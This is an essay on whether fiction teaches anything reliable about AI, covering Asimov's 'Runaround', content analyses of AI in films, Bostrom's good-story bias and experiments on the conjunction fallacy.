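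"Runaround" shows how much a story's reliability depends on the topic. Carbon monoxide threatens the robot Speedy because it reacts with iron to form a volatile compound, iron carbonyl. Asimov was a graduate student in chemistry, and the reaction is real. The story also puts a mining station on Mercury's "Sunside", because astronomers in 1942 believed that the planet always kept the same side toward the Sun. Radar measurements in 1965 showed that it doesn't. Asimov was sincere and well informed on both points, but a reader who trusted him would have ended up with one true belief and one false one.

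Nobody in 1942 had built a machine that understood spoken orders, so Asimov could not have been well informed about how one would behave, and readers can't treat his stories as reliable testimony about it. Testimony is a limited defense of most AI fiction for the same reason, because an author who knows how present systems work can pass on facts about them but can't report on systems that don't exist yet.

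### Stories as thought experiments

Noël Carroll's defense of fiction doesn't depend on the author's reliability. "The Wheel of Virtue" (2002) answers three objections, which Baccarini (2010) restates in *Reflective Equilibrium, Art and Moral Knowledge*: that what art teaches is banal, that it comes without evidence and that it comes without argument. Carroll replies that philosophers use invented cases to test and clarify concepts, and that these cases count as a source of knowledge even though nobody has observed them. They work because the reader already has the concept and learns what it involves by applying it to the case. Some novels let readers do the same, so anyone who rejects those novels for lack of evidence has to reject the philosophers' cases as well.

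In Carroll's "The Wheel of Virtue", the wheel is a set of characters who have some virtue to different degrees or in different ways. Carroll's example is E. M. Forster's *Howards End*, where readers can compare characters by how they combine imagination with practical sense. Readers sharpen their idea of the virtue by sorting the characters, but they don't learn how many people have it.

Catherine Elgin explains the same kind of learning through exemplification. A tailor's swatch serves as a sample of its color and weave, but not of its size. Elgin holds that a laboratory experiment works similarly, because the scientist arranges things so that one feature stands out from everything that normally obscures it. A novelist can do this with invented people. When Jane Austen confines a novel to a few families in a country village, she controls the conditions much as an experimenter would.

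An obvious difficulty is that a swatch really has its color, whereas Speedy doesn't exist and has never been stuck. Elgin can answer that the story displays a pattern, a fixed pull toward something and a push away from it that grows at close range. A reader who has grasped the pattern can look for it elsewhere. Rats showed it in experiments in the 1940s. After receiving both food and electric shocks at the end of an alley, they ran partway down it and stopped. But the experiments are the evidence that real creatures behave like this, and the story only helps someone recognize the pattern.

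*Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) sets out Currie's reasons for doubting that novels work as thought experiments. Good thought experiments in science and philosophy are short and deal with one precisely stated problem, while the novels that people praise for their wisdom are long and full of subplots, surprises and characters who stir up strong feelings. A reader who accepts a moral view because a likable character holds it has been given no reason for it. Some philosophers distrust even short thought experiments, because they ask people to extend their judgment from ordinary situations to very strange ones.

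These objections are stronger against Henry James's novels than against "Runaround", a short story about one technical problem. Even with a longer work, a reader can ask whether its point holds without the plot.

Currie and colleagues themselves defend one use of invented cases. To learn how a plan could fail before it does, people imagine events that fit the plan and still end badly. The 1964 film *Fail Safe* does this with an accidental American nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. If the filmmakers had described the safeguards correctly, viewers would have had grounds for thinking nuclear war more likely than they had before. But it is widely accepted that the filmmakers got the procedures wrong. Viewers could therefore learn little about the real bombers from the film, even if its reasoning from the safeguards to the disaster was good.

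Alex Fisher, in *In defence of fictional examples* (forthcoming in *The Philosophical Quarterly*), argues that philosophers can sometimes gain by borrowing examples from existing fiction. One likely advantage is that the original author wasn't trying to prove the philosopher's point. Uckelman (2024), in *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology*, argues that writing speculative fiction is itself a way of doing philosophy. Asimov had to find a situation in which his sensible-looking laws of robotics would fail, and that search probably taught him more about the laws than stating them had.

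### What the deadlock depends on

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments*, the central question about thought experiments is how people can learn about reality just by thinking, and where the new information comes from. The deadlock in "Runaround" follows from the assumptions about Speedy, without any new information from outside, and a reader can check this with a little arithmetic.

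Suppose, using invented numbers, that the order pulls Speedy toward the pool with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 12 ÷ r, where r is the distance to the pool in kilometers.

| Distance from the pool | Pull of the order | Push of the danger | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km | 4 | 2 | Moves closer |
| 4 km | 4 | 3 | Moves closer |
| 3 km | 4 | 4 | Neither approaches nor retreats |
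| 2 km | 4 | 6 | Moves away |

The robot ends up 3 km away whichever side it starts from. At that distance neither rule stops it from moving sideways, so it is free to circle. The engineers in the story first try to move Speedy by using chemicals to increase the danger. In the example, raising the push to 20 ÷ r moves the balance point out to 5 km, where the robot is still stuck. With the original push, a firmer order of strength 6 would bring it in to 2 km. If the danger had a maximum strength, an order stronger than that would get the robot all the way to the pool.

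The arithmetic also shows that the deadlock depends on how the laws are implemented. Asimov's wording ranks them strictly, so a robot must protect itself only as long as this doesn't conflict with obeying orders. A robot that followed this ranking exactly would walk to the pool and take the damage, even if the order was casual. Speedy gets stuck because its builders turned the ranking into forces of varying strength that can cancel out. Strictly ranked rules can still deadlock, but only when the options tie under every rule that applies. This could happen if two people were in equal danger in opposite directions and the robot could reach only one.

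The circling requires weighted rules, a danger that grows as the robot approaches, and a robot that doesn't plan ahead. Speedy responds to whichever force is stronger at each moment. A robot that compared whole trips would decide whether the selenium was worth the expected damage, and would then either fetch it or stay at the base.

None of this requires trusting Asimov, and it is more precise than the banal lesson that instructions can conflict. Stolnitz could fairly say that an engineer might have worked it out without the story, but much knowledge is available from more than one source, as Vidmar's milk example shows.

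### Seeing what matters in a situation

In *Love's Knowledge* (1990), Martha Nussbaum argues that living well depends on noticing what matters in a particular situation, and that general rules can't replace this ability. People improve it through practice, which takes attention to detail and the right emotions. In her view, a good novel gives readers this practice because they follow particular people closely and care about them. A summary of the novel's moral would leave out most of the detail and emotion that the practice requires.

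One of Nussbaum's main examples is Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, in which Maggie Verver and her father Adam have to let go of each other. Nussbaum focuses on the moment when Adam pictures Maggie as a sea creature. Through this image he comes to see her as a free woman with a life of her own, and Nussbaum thinks no plainer description would have the same effect. Milligan (2019), in *Thought Experiments and Novels*, accordingly holds that novels and thought experiments fail under different conditions. A thought experiment fails if it neither yields a knowable proposition nor contributes to an argument, but that would be the wrong standard for a novel like this one.

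Currie and colleagues ask how anyone could tell whether James is right about people like the Ververs. The psychology he portrays is too intricate to compare with any established model of human behavior, and his late style is so demanding that readers may have little attention left for judging whether the psychology is plausible. Novels meant to show what an experience is like raise a similar problem. A reader may come away with a strong sense of what prison is like, but only someone who has been there can say whether that sense is accurate.

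A story can also train people to notice the wrong things. Baccarini discusses *Triumph of the Will*, the Nazi propaganda film, which could lead a viewer to see something admirable in Nazism. Following the philosopher James O. Young, he argues that audiences should test an artist's perspective against their past experience, and he adds that they should use everything else they know. *The Great Dictator*, Charlie Chaplin's satire of Hitler, passes that test and *Triumph of the Will* doesn't. On this account, fiction draws people's attention to something, and they use ordinary knowledge and reasoning to judge whether it deserves that attention.

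The test works reasonably well for marriage, grief or tyranny, because readers can compare the story with their experience or knowledge of history, but it works badly for superhuman machines. A reader of "Runaround" may well notice how much can depend on a casually worded order, and can compare this with orders that people give each other. They may also feel that they now know how a robot with conflicting rules would behave in conversation, but they cannot check that impression, and neither could Asimov.

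### Beliefs that readers put into a story

Readers also supply much of a story. David Lewis's "Truth in Fiction" (1978) gives the standard account of how they do this. Conan Doyle never wrote that Sherlock Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, but it is true in the stories, because Holmes lives in Baker Street and readers assume that the rest of London is laid out as it really is.

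On Lewis's account, a claim is true in a story if it holds in certain possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have been. These are the worlds that differ least from some baseline, out of all those in which someone tells the story as known fact. In one version the baseline is the actual world, and in the other it is the world as people in the author's community generally believed it to be.

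The choice of baseline can change what happens in the story. In one case, Holmes concludes that a snake climbed down a bell rope to reach its victim. Lewis cites an argument that the snake was a Russell's viper, a species that can't climb ropes. If the baseline is the actual world, Holmes got the case wrong, but if it is common Victorian beliefs, the snake climbed the rope and Holmes was right.

Other stories also fill in what a story leaves unsaid. Lewis imagines writing a tale about a dragon without mentioning fire. The dragon may still breathe fire in the tale, because dragons in that sort of story do. Someone who has seen many films about hostile computers could likewise assume that a new fictional computer is hostile before it has done anything.

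Problems arise when readers take these beliefs back out of the story. Tamar Gendler, whom Stokke quotes, distinguishes two ways of exporting something from a story. A reader can take out what the author deliberately put in, as with testimony, or something that becomes clear from thinking about the story, as with a model. Lewis's account suggests that readers can also take out what they themselves put in. Suppose a reader already believes that machines always do exactly what their rules require. The reader fills the gaps in "Runaround" with this belief, sees Speedy behave accordingly, and finishes more confident that real machines are like that. The reader has learned nothing about machines, because the belief would hold in the story as they imagine it whether or not it was true of real machines.

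Lewis thought that fiction could establish some things. In a later postscript, he argued that if someone can write a coherent story about a dignified beggar, that shows there could be one. "Runaround" similarly shows that a machine could be caught between two rules, and the arithmetic confirms it.

The story can't establish that such rules will govern real machines. Asimov assumed that they would. Developers shape the behavior of today's language models mainly through training. Even when they write down principles for a model, they have to test whether it follows them. To find out whether a particular model would get stuck between two instructions, they would have to give it both and watch what it does.

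## What AI fiction depicts and what storytelling leaves out

Writers of AI fiction, Asimov included, can make their machines behave however they like, but readers and viewers have to enjoy the result. This affects which futures reach an audience. Several research groups have surveyed what large numbers of films and books depict. Most were interested in public attitudes rather than forecasting, but their counts also show what storytellers prefer.

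### Four hopes and four fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and nonfictional works and identifies four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity |
| Ease: nobody has to work | Obsolescence: people become redundant |
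| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

They argue that control connects the two sides of each pair. In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, which alone covers half of the table's lower rows, robots free people from work, people become redundant and stop having children, and then the robots revolt. Uprising is only one of the eight ideas, although it dominates arguments about *The Terminator*.

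A list of recurring ideas doesn't show how common each one is. The sample also mixes novels with nonfiction, so the list alone can't show what storytelling adds.

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) describes AI stories in the English-speaking West as favoring humanlike bodies and utopian or dystopian extremes, with little variety in their authors, characters and kinds of AI. The report summarizes four workshops with more than 150 experts and isn't a systematic review, so it is better evidence of what specialists have noticed than of how many stories fit the description. One speaker, however, had examined the subtitles of more than 100,000 films and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in those about AI.

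### How often the machine is the villain

The largest count is in *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from the newsletter Stat Significant. It trained a model to pick out films with an AI character from more than 24,000 Wikipedia summaries and classify the character as friend or foe. It found that AI appears in nearly 15% of this decade's mainstream films and is the villain about half the time, a share that has hardly changed in seventy years. The newsletter gives no error rate for the model. Half in jest, it converts the result into a 50% chance that AI will try to annihilate humanity, but many film villains have smaller aims, such as HAL, who tries to kill the crew of one ship.

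*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) used a program to group passages that share vocabulary in 565 pages of synopses for 113 films. The largest of the six groups, named "antagonist", has 27% of the classified text. It comes mainly from the *Terminator* films, and its typical words include "shoot", "gun" and "run". In the next largest group, "support", with 22%, AI helps people. Most of it comes from *Star Wars*, and its typical words include "fight", "battle" and "destroy". So about half of the classified text is in groups with combat vocabulary, whichever side the AI is on. The group about governments and the military has only 8%.

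These are shares of text rather than films, so a franchise with long synopses counts for more. Single films also affect the results. The typical words include "falcon", "coop" and "enigma", evidently because of the spaceship in *Star Wars*, the hero of *Interstellar* and the code machine in *The Imitation Game*.

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) got a more negative result in *SciFi-Benchmark*, while writing ethics tests for AI models. They had a language model recall decisions that machines make in 824 works, and asked people which decisions they would want a machine to make. The fictional machines chose acceptably only 21.2% of the time. However, the researchers had asked for works in which a machine does something ethical or unethical, which favors moral crises over routine work. People labeled answers to only 51 of the 9,056 questions, and the language model misremembered some plots.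 In its version of *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks to preserve life on Earth, but in the film Skynet is protecting itself.

AI looks friendlier in written fiction, judging by *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022). Experts from a Japanese association of science fiction writers picked 115 fictional AI systems, 93 of which first appeared in novels. Two experts rated the systems' traits from 0 to 1 and largely agreed, and friendliness to humans averaged about 0.73. But the sample was chosen for variety, and where several systems were alike, only the original was kept, so a character like Skynet would count once however often it was imitated. All but eight of the 115 also come from Japan or the United States. The sample is therefore a poor guide to what audiences usually see, although it is a good guide to the range of what writers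 have imagined.

All such figures depend on what counts as AI. According to SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024), a search for "artificial intelligence" on the film database IMDb returned 735 results in 2020, while Peiro and colleagues ended up with 113 films from the same database. Nadine Hammele, whose book SocietyByte describes, excluded cyborgs and robots from alien planets. This would presumably exclude the droids of *Star Wars* and much of the helpful AI that Peiro and colleagues found.

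Audiences see plenty of friendly machines, though few films without fighting, so the common complaint that fiction makes AI evil seems only partly right.

### Good-story bias

Bostrom (2002) noted in *Existential Risks* that people get much of what they hear about the future from fiction. Futures that make good stories come to feel familiar and realistic, so people overestimate how likely they are, while other futures seem far-fetched. He called this good-story bias. His example was a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Studios don't make such films because they wouldn't be much fun to watch, but Bostrom thought this outcome might be much more probable than human heroes beating an army of robots.

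Bostrom suggested that people who recognize the bias toward good stories should consider boring futures more likely and dramatic ones less likely. He expected this to shift concern toward disasters that make poor stories, and possibly to raise estimates of the total risk of disaster. He was right to say only "possibly", because success is often boring too. In *WarGames* (1983), a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war and learns at the last moment that nobody can win one. A version in which a technician notices the fault in the first ten minutes and restores a backup would attract few viewers. Films like *WarGames* lead viewers to underrate both sudden disasters and routine repairs, and Bostrom's argument doesn't show which error is larger.

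In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal calls Asimov's laws of robotics a storytelling device. Asimov would have had no plots if robots had followed the laws without trouble, so his stories show rules failing far more often than they would have to in a world that used them.

"Biases of Science Fiction" (2006), a short Overcoming Bias post by the economist Robin Hanson, consists mostly of a 1990 passage by John Cramer, a physicist and science fiction author, on why good storytelling and accurate prophecy don't mix. Stories need conflict, Cramer wrote, and an overly powerful technology spoils the suspense. The future has to resemble the present, or readers get lost. Writers follow a small group of people, although most real revolutions involve thousands of key players. And a character can't be much more intelligent than the author. Hanson added that he would love to see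 a more detailed analysis. For AI, one can at least work out which belief each convention distorts.

### An enemy people can fight

At the end of *The Terminator*, a waitress crushes the killing machine in a hydraulic press. The machine is much stronger than she is, but she still has a chance, because audiences lose interest in a fight that one side can't win. The film therefore makes a battle between people and machines seem more likely than it is, and makes people's chances of winning one seem better than they are. An AI system far more capable than its opponents might not need to fight them.

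### Bodies and faces

The Royal Society gives several reasons why fictional AI usually looks human. People take themselves as the model of an intelligent being, they imagine machines doing human jobs, and film and television are visual media. Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina* (2014), has a face and a woman's figure, and much of the plot depends on a young man's attraction to her. Viewers who rely on such films will look for danger in humanoid robots and underrate software without a body. British newspapers reinforce this habit by illustrating articles about AI safety with the Terminator.

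Japanese fiction shows that giving AI a body and making it menacing are separate conventions. Fictional AI in Japan usually has a body too, but the Royal Society's report names Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat, as the figure people there most often use to portray intelligent machines. If the idea of an intelligent machine led naturally to hostility, one would expect hostile machines to be just as prominent in Japan.

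Filmmakers can depict an AI without a body, but the film suffers for it. The villain of the recent *Mission: Impossible* films is a program called the Entity, and Stat Significant complains that it is boring. The heroes stand around debating its plan in scene after scene because the Entity has no body to show on screen.

### Motives an audience can follow

In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), a peacekeeping program concludes that peace requires the end of humanity, and it explains its reasoning at length because audiences want to know why a villain acts. A viewer who generalizes from such villains to real systems will overrate the chance that a dangerous AI has a grievance or principle that people could recognize and argue with, and underrate the harm from aims that mean nothing to anyone. Bostrom's imagined AI, for example, is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people,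 into them.

Cramer's point about intelligence also applies here. A screenwriter can only give a machine a plan that a screenwriter could think of, and probably one that an audience can follow in two hours. This makes highly intelligent AI seem more predictable than it would be. Writers can partly avoid this limit by stating that a character solved a problem without giving the solution. Tony Stark, the inventor in the *Iron Man* films, works out time travel in one night, and the audience doesn't need to verify his solution.

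### A struggle that lasts

Films about wars with machines need human survivors, because the story would end too soon if the machines won quickly. In *The Matrix*, the machines keep billions of people alive to draw energy from their bodies. This is a terrible way to generate power, since people use more energy in food than they give back, but it leaves somebody to rebel. Such films lead viewers to overestimate how long people would have to respond to an attack and how likely they would be to get another chance after losing.

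The same convention also leaves out takeovers that are too slow, such as the one Butler expected, which would be hard to film because it would have no decisive moment. People who know AI mainly from films may therefore underrate both very fast and very gradual changes.

### Heroes who matter

In *Transcendence* (2014), the scientist Evelyn Caster and her husband create a dangerous AI from his mind, and at the end she gives her life to shut it down. The film makes individual inventors and individual courage seem more important than they are likely to be, and companies, regulators and the thousands of engineers Cramer had in mind seem less important.

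*Who Makes AI?* (Cave, Dihal and colleagues, 2023) started from 1,413 films with high revenues or major prizes, found AI in 142 of them, and identified 116 AI creators in 86 films. A third of these creators were geniuses, and 37 of the 38 geniuses were male. A corporation makes the AI in 32 of the 86 films, although only ten of those have no individual scientist in charge.

Their main finding is one of the few that researchers can compare with reality. Male characters and corporations led by men made up 92% of the AI creators on screen, while men make up 78% of the actual AI workforce. A viewer who relied on the films would correctly believe that most AI researchers are men but would overestimate their share by 14 percentage points. The comparison is rough, since the films span a century and the workforce figure is recent. For most other beliefs in this debate, such as how a highly capable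 AI would behave, nobody has a real figure to compare with the fictional one.

### What written fiction can do

Defenders of science fiction can object that most of these conventions are specific to film. A novelist doesn't need actors and can spend a chapter on a committee. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson points to hard science fiction, the small part of the genre whose writers try hard to be realistic, and to a loose community of people who make serious projections.

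E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) breaks nearly every convention of AI fiction. People live underground in separate rooms, and a worldwide Machine with no face or desires supplies their food, air, music and conversation. They gradually come to worship it and forget how it works. When it starts to fail, they complain about the music, get used to the faults and wait for repairs, until the repair system breaks down too. Kuno, the one rebel, foresees the collapse but changes nothing, and he dies with the others.

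Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) gives its robots bodies and a motive that readers can follow, but the humans never get a fair fight, and heroism makes no difference. The small black robots follow their orders to serve people and guard them from harm. They take over all work, forbid anything that might hurt someone, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor tries to destroy them and fails. The other main character, a salesman, ends the story with nothing to do and pretends to be content because he fears the operation.

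The objection is correct about what written fiction can do, but most written fiction still follows the conventions. Cramer's list describes written stories. Human-type AI was also the most common of the four types in Osawa and colleagues' mostly literary sample, with 46 of the 115. A second type, with 25, runs networks and facilities. All of its examples date from 1970 or later, though Forster's Machine would have fitted it sixty years earlier. Far fewer people have read Forster or Williamson than have seen *The Terminator*, so the better stories do little to offset the effect Bostrom described.

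Breaking a convention doesn't make a story accurate either. Williamson's robots are never clumsy, never run short of parts and never disagree, because he needed them to be perfect for the ending to work.

### Whether readers can correct for the filter

In principle, someone who knew exactly how storytelling selects plots could undo the selection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writers think up 100 plots about AI, 20 with robot wars and 80 with something quieter. Studios film half of the robot wars and one in twenty of the quiet plots. Audiences then see 10 robot wars and 4 quiet films, so robot wars make up 71% of the films but only 20% of the ideas. A viewer who knew both rates could divide by them:

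10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 robot wars, and 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80 quiet plots

But nobody has measured these rates, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the viewer guesses that studios film one in ten quiet plots, robot wars make up an estimated 33% of the ideas. If the guess is one in forty, they make up 11%. If studios film no quiet plots at all, the viewer can't estimate the share, because there are no quiet films from which to calculate the number of quiet ideas.

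Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's example in his essay on fictional evidence, but he thinks correcting for such distortions is not enough, because stories don't contain probabilities. Even a perfect correction here would recover only the share of the writers' ideas that involve robot wars (20%), not the probability of a robot war.

Storytelling conventions make AI look both more violent and easier to defeat than it may turn out to be. Correcting only the first distortion can make someone's view less accurate. For example, a person might dismiss robot armies because films need physical enemies, but still assume that people would have time to organize and a fair chance of winning.

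The conventions are more useful as a list of things to look for. After watching *WarGames*, a viewer can ask what would happen if the computer gave no warning, if nobody understood its aims, or if a routine safety procedure caught the fault on the first day. The answers depend on how real military computers work and how often their safeguards have failed.

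## Experiments on how added detail changes judged probability

Storytelling conventions affect which futures people hear about, and the detail in stories could also mislead them. A future described with causes and motives can seem more probable than the same future stated in a few words. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly with descriptions of a sentence or two.

### Linda and the physicians

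*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports the best-known experiment, in which 142 students read a description of an imaginary woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined antinuclear demonstrations. The students judged which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which breaks the conjunction rule because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

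Tversky and Kahneman think people answer by judging how well Linda resembles a type of person, which they call the representativeness heuristic. Linda doesn't sound like a bank teller but does sound like a feminist, so adding feminism improves the resemblance while lowering the probability. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

The error was hard to remove. When the researchers reworded the plain option to make clear that Linda the bank teller might or might not be a feminist, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. When students could win $10 by betting on one of the two statements, 56% bet on the feminist bank teller. Training in statistics helped when the comparison was obvious, and only 36% of graduate students with several statistics courses made the error. But when the two statements appeared in a list of eight, 85%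 of doctoral students in decision science made it.

Expertise didn't prevent the error either. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians problems such as one about a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in her lung. The physicians ranked her possible symptoms by likelihood. The list included partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such patients, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical symptom. Across five problems, an average of 91% judged the pair more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

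Of the 62 physicians who answered a question about how they had read "partial paralysis," 60 said they took it as one symptom among possible others. Their ranking would have been reasonable if they had taken it to mean paralysis and nothing else. When the researchers showed another 24 physicians their own errors, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

### Why a cause makes a story convincing

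Linda's feminism fits her character but doesn't explain why she would work in a bank. In a plot, one event leads to another, and this connection affects judged probability separately from how well a detail fits a character.

Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey of adult men. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second statement can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. For another group, the longer statement was that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated man, Mr. G., was over 55, and only 29% chose it. Each claim was as probable on its own as before, so the link between age and heart attacks accounted for about half of the errors.

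The explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are to occur together. Students estimated, on average, that 59% of men over 55 had had a heart attack. Those who made the error estimated, on average, that 45% of all men were both over 55 and had had one. They hadn't simply confused the two questions, or they would have answered about 59% to the second as well. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the estimate for older men acted as an anchor that raised the other estimate.

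Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. One problem described a meek importer with a conviction for smuggling who was under police investigation. When students compared two statements about him, 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the statement about the killing included the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. The longer statement covers fewer cases because it excludes killings out of revenge or in self-defense, but it gives readers a reason they may not have thought of.

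The experiment that most closely resembles the use of scenarios took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high.

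Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a forecaster thinks that an invasion of Poland has a 2% probability, and that relations would break down in 20% of cases after an invasion. Then:

P(invasion and suspension) = 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4%

The suspension alone must have a probability of at least 0.4%, since it could also happen for other reasons. But a forecaster who doesn't think of Poland may see no way a suspension could happen and answer 0.14%. A forecaster who reads about the invasion thinks of the 20% chance that it would lead to a suspension, and may give too little weight to the 2% chance of an invasion.

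The two averages in Istanbul can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong. The story may have made the forecasters too confident, or they may have overlooked a real danger when they read the short question. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both kinds of error. Neither event happened in 1983, but that doesn't show which of two probabilities below 1% was more accurate. A defender of scenarios could therefore say that a good one corrects an estimate that was too low.

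Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. But they object to relying mainly on scenarios to assess probabilities, both because of the conjunction fallacy and because a scenario favors an outcome with one plausible route over an equally probable outcome with many unlikely ones. The success of a careful plan makes a good story, but the plan could fail through any of a hundred mishaps, none of which looks likely enough to write about. In stories about AI, this could make either a machine's plan for taking over or a company's plan for controlling the machine look too reliable.

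### The dispute over wording and frequencies

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the error came largely from how the researchers asked the question. He preferred to tell participants that 100 people fit Linda's description, then ask how many are bank tellers and how many are both bank tellers and active feminists. Far fewer people make the error when asked this way, and one study found it in 22% of participants. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* covers the exchange up to 1996.

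Tversky and Kahneman had already found something similar. In another version of the heart-attack problem, 65% of students made the error when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated numbers out of 100 men. The rate fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55. Both sides accepted these results but explained them differently. Gigerenzer argued that if people judged by resemblance, the format shouldn't matter, because Linda resembles a feminist just as much in either format. Kahneman and Tversky replied that counting people makes it obvious that one group contains the other, so people correct an answer that still feels right.

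To test this, Kahneman and Tversky told students about 1,000 women like Linda and asked some of them to estimate both how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. Of these students, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. Other students estimated only one of the two numbers, and those asked about feminist bank tellers gave significantly higher estimates than those asked about bank tellers. Gigerenzer objected that no individual student in these separate groups had given contradictory answers. Kahneman and Tversky replied that, by the same argument, a trial couldn't show that one drug works better than another unless some patient had taken both. Their reply is convincing when applied to stories, because a reader normally sees only the detailed version and has nothing to compare it with.

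Gigerenzer also held that probability theory doesn't apply to single events. Linda either is a bank teller or isn't, so on this view people who rank "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller" haven't broken any law of probability. The position is consistent, but it would also rule out giving a probability to an AI takeover, since there is only one future in which it could happen.

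Ralph Hertwig, who worked with Gigerenzer, objected that the word "and" is ambiguous. "She invited friends and colleagues" usually means she invited both groups, not only the colleagues who were also friends. Someone who reads "bank tellers and feminists" that way would be right to give it a higher number than "bank tellers" alone.

Hertwig and Kahneman tested this together in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They agreed to compare "bank tellers and feminists" with "bank tellers and are feminists". The second phrase is much harder to read as two separate groups. A second profile described James, a rebellious dropout who came from a bohemian family and traveled to Asia to learn crafts. Participants estimated how many of 100 people like James were Republicans, or how many were Republicans and artists.

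In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 1,032 people recruited online, and registered their predictions and analysis beforehand. The table gives average estimates out of 100.

| Experiment | Bank tellers | Bank tellers and feminists | Bank tellers and are feminists | Republicans | Republicans and artists | Republicans and are artists |
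|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, first | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 28.9 | 33.1 | 32.0 |
| 2001, second | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 | 19.8 | 42.7 | 20.0 |
| 2001, third | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 | 12.7 | 22.9 | 21.4 |
| 2021 replication | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

The second experiment of 2001 supports Hertwig, because the clearer wording removed the effect for both profiles. The other two experiments support Kahneman, at least for Linda, but they included extra descriptions for participants to judge, which may have encouraged comparisons. Chandrashekar and colleagues left these out, as in the second 2001 experiment, and still found that people estimated about twice as many feminist bank tellers as bank tellers. The two wordings made no difference, so the ambiguity of "and" doesn't explain the result for Linda.

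The 2021 replication found no effect for James. The gap between the two parts of his description may have been too small, since the conjunction fallacy tends to be most common when one part seems very likely and the other very unlikely. People estimated 58 feminists and 10 bank tellers among 100 people like Linda, but 36 artists and 18 Republicans among 100 people like James. The only 2001 experiment that found the effect for James with both wordings also had the widest gap for him, 47 artists to 13 Republicans. This explanation is a guess from a few averages, but the result for James shows that adding a fitting detail doesn't always raise people's estimates.

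*Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) compared judgments about people with choices in a game that has no characters. A single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag, while a team of two wins only if both members draw blue. If the single player has two blue chips out of ten, and one team member has two and the other eight, the single player wins 20% of the time and the team 16%. In an earlier study of the game, 29% of adults picked the team when the single player's chances were poor, compared with 9% when those chances were good.

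In three preregistered studies, Marshall and Meins found that adults who made more errors in the chip game also tended to make more errors about people. Misreading Linda's description can't explain errors about chips, so part of the cause seems to be more general. But thinking aloud reduced only the errors about people, which suggests that the two tasks also involve different kinds of thinking.

### Imagining an event

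All these experiments concern the probability of a whole description. A reader who finishes *AI 2027* seldom estimates the probability that every event in it will happen, but may well form a new opinion about whether AI could take over. The Linda problem, which Gary Marcus has cited against *AI 2027*, doesn't measure this change of opinion. Experiments on imagination come closer to measuring it.

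Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did, even though they had learned nothing new about the election. Carroll found a similar but less consistent effect when people imagined a good or bad season for a college football team.

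Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) found that people judged events in their own lives, such as being arrested or winning a contest, more likely after imagining them. They also tested the effects of imagining outside the laboratory, using cable television, which was then new. Some residents of Tempe, Arizona, heard about its benefits, while others imagined enjoying them. About 20% of those who only heard about cable later subscribed, compared with about 47% of those who imagined using it. Imagining can therefore affect what people do as well as the probabilities they give, though subscribing to cable is a choice and not a forecast.

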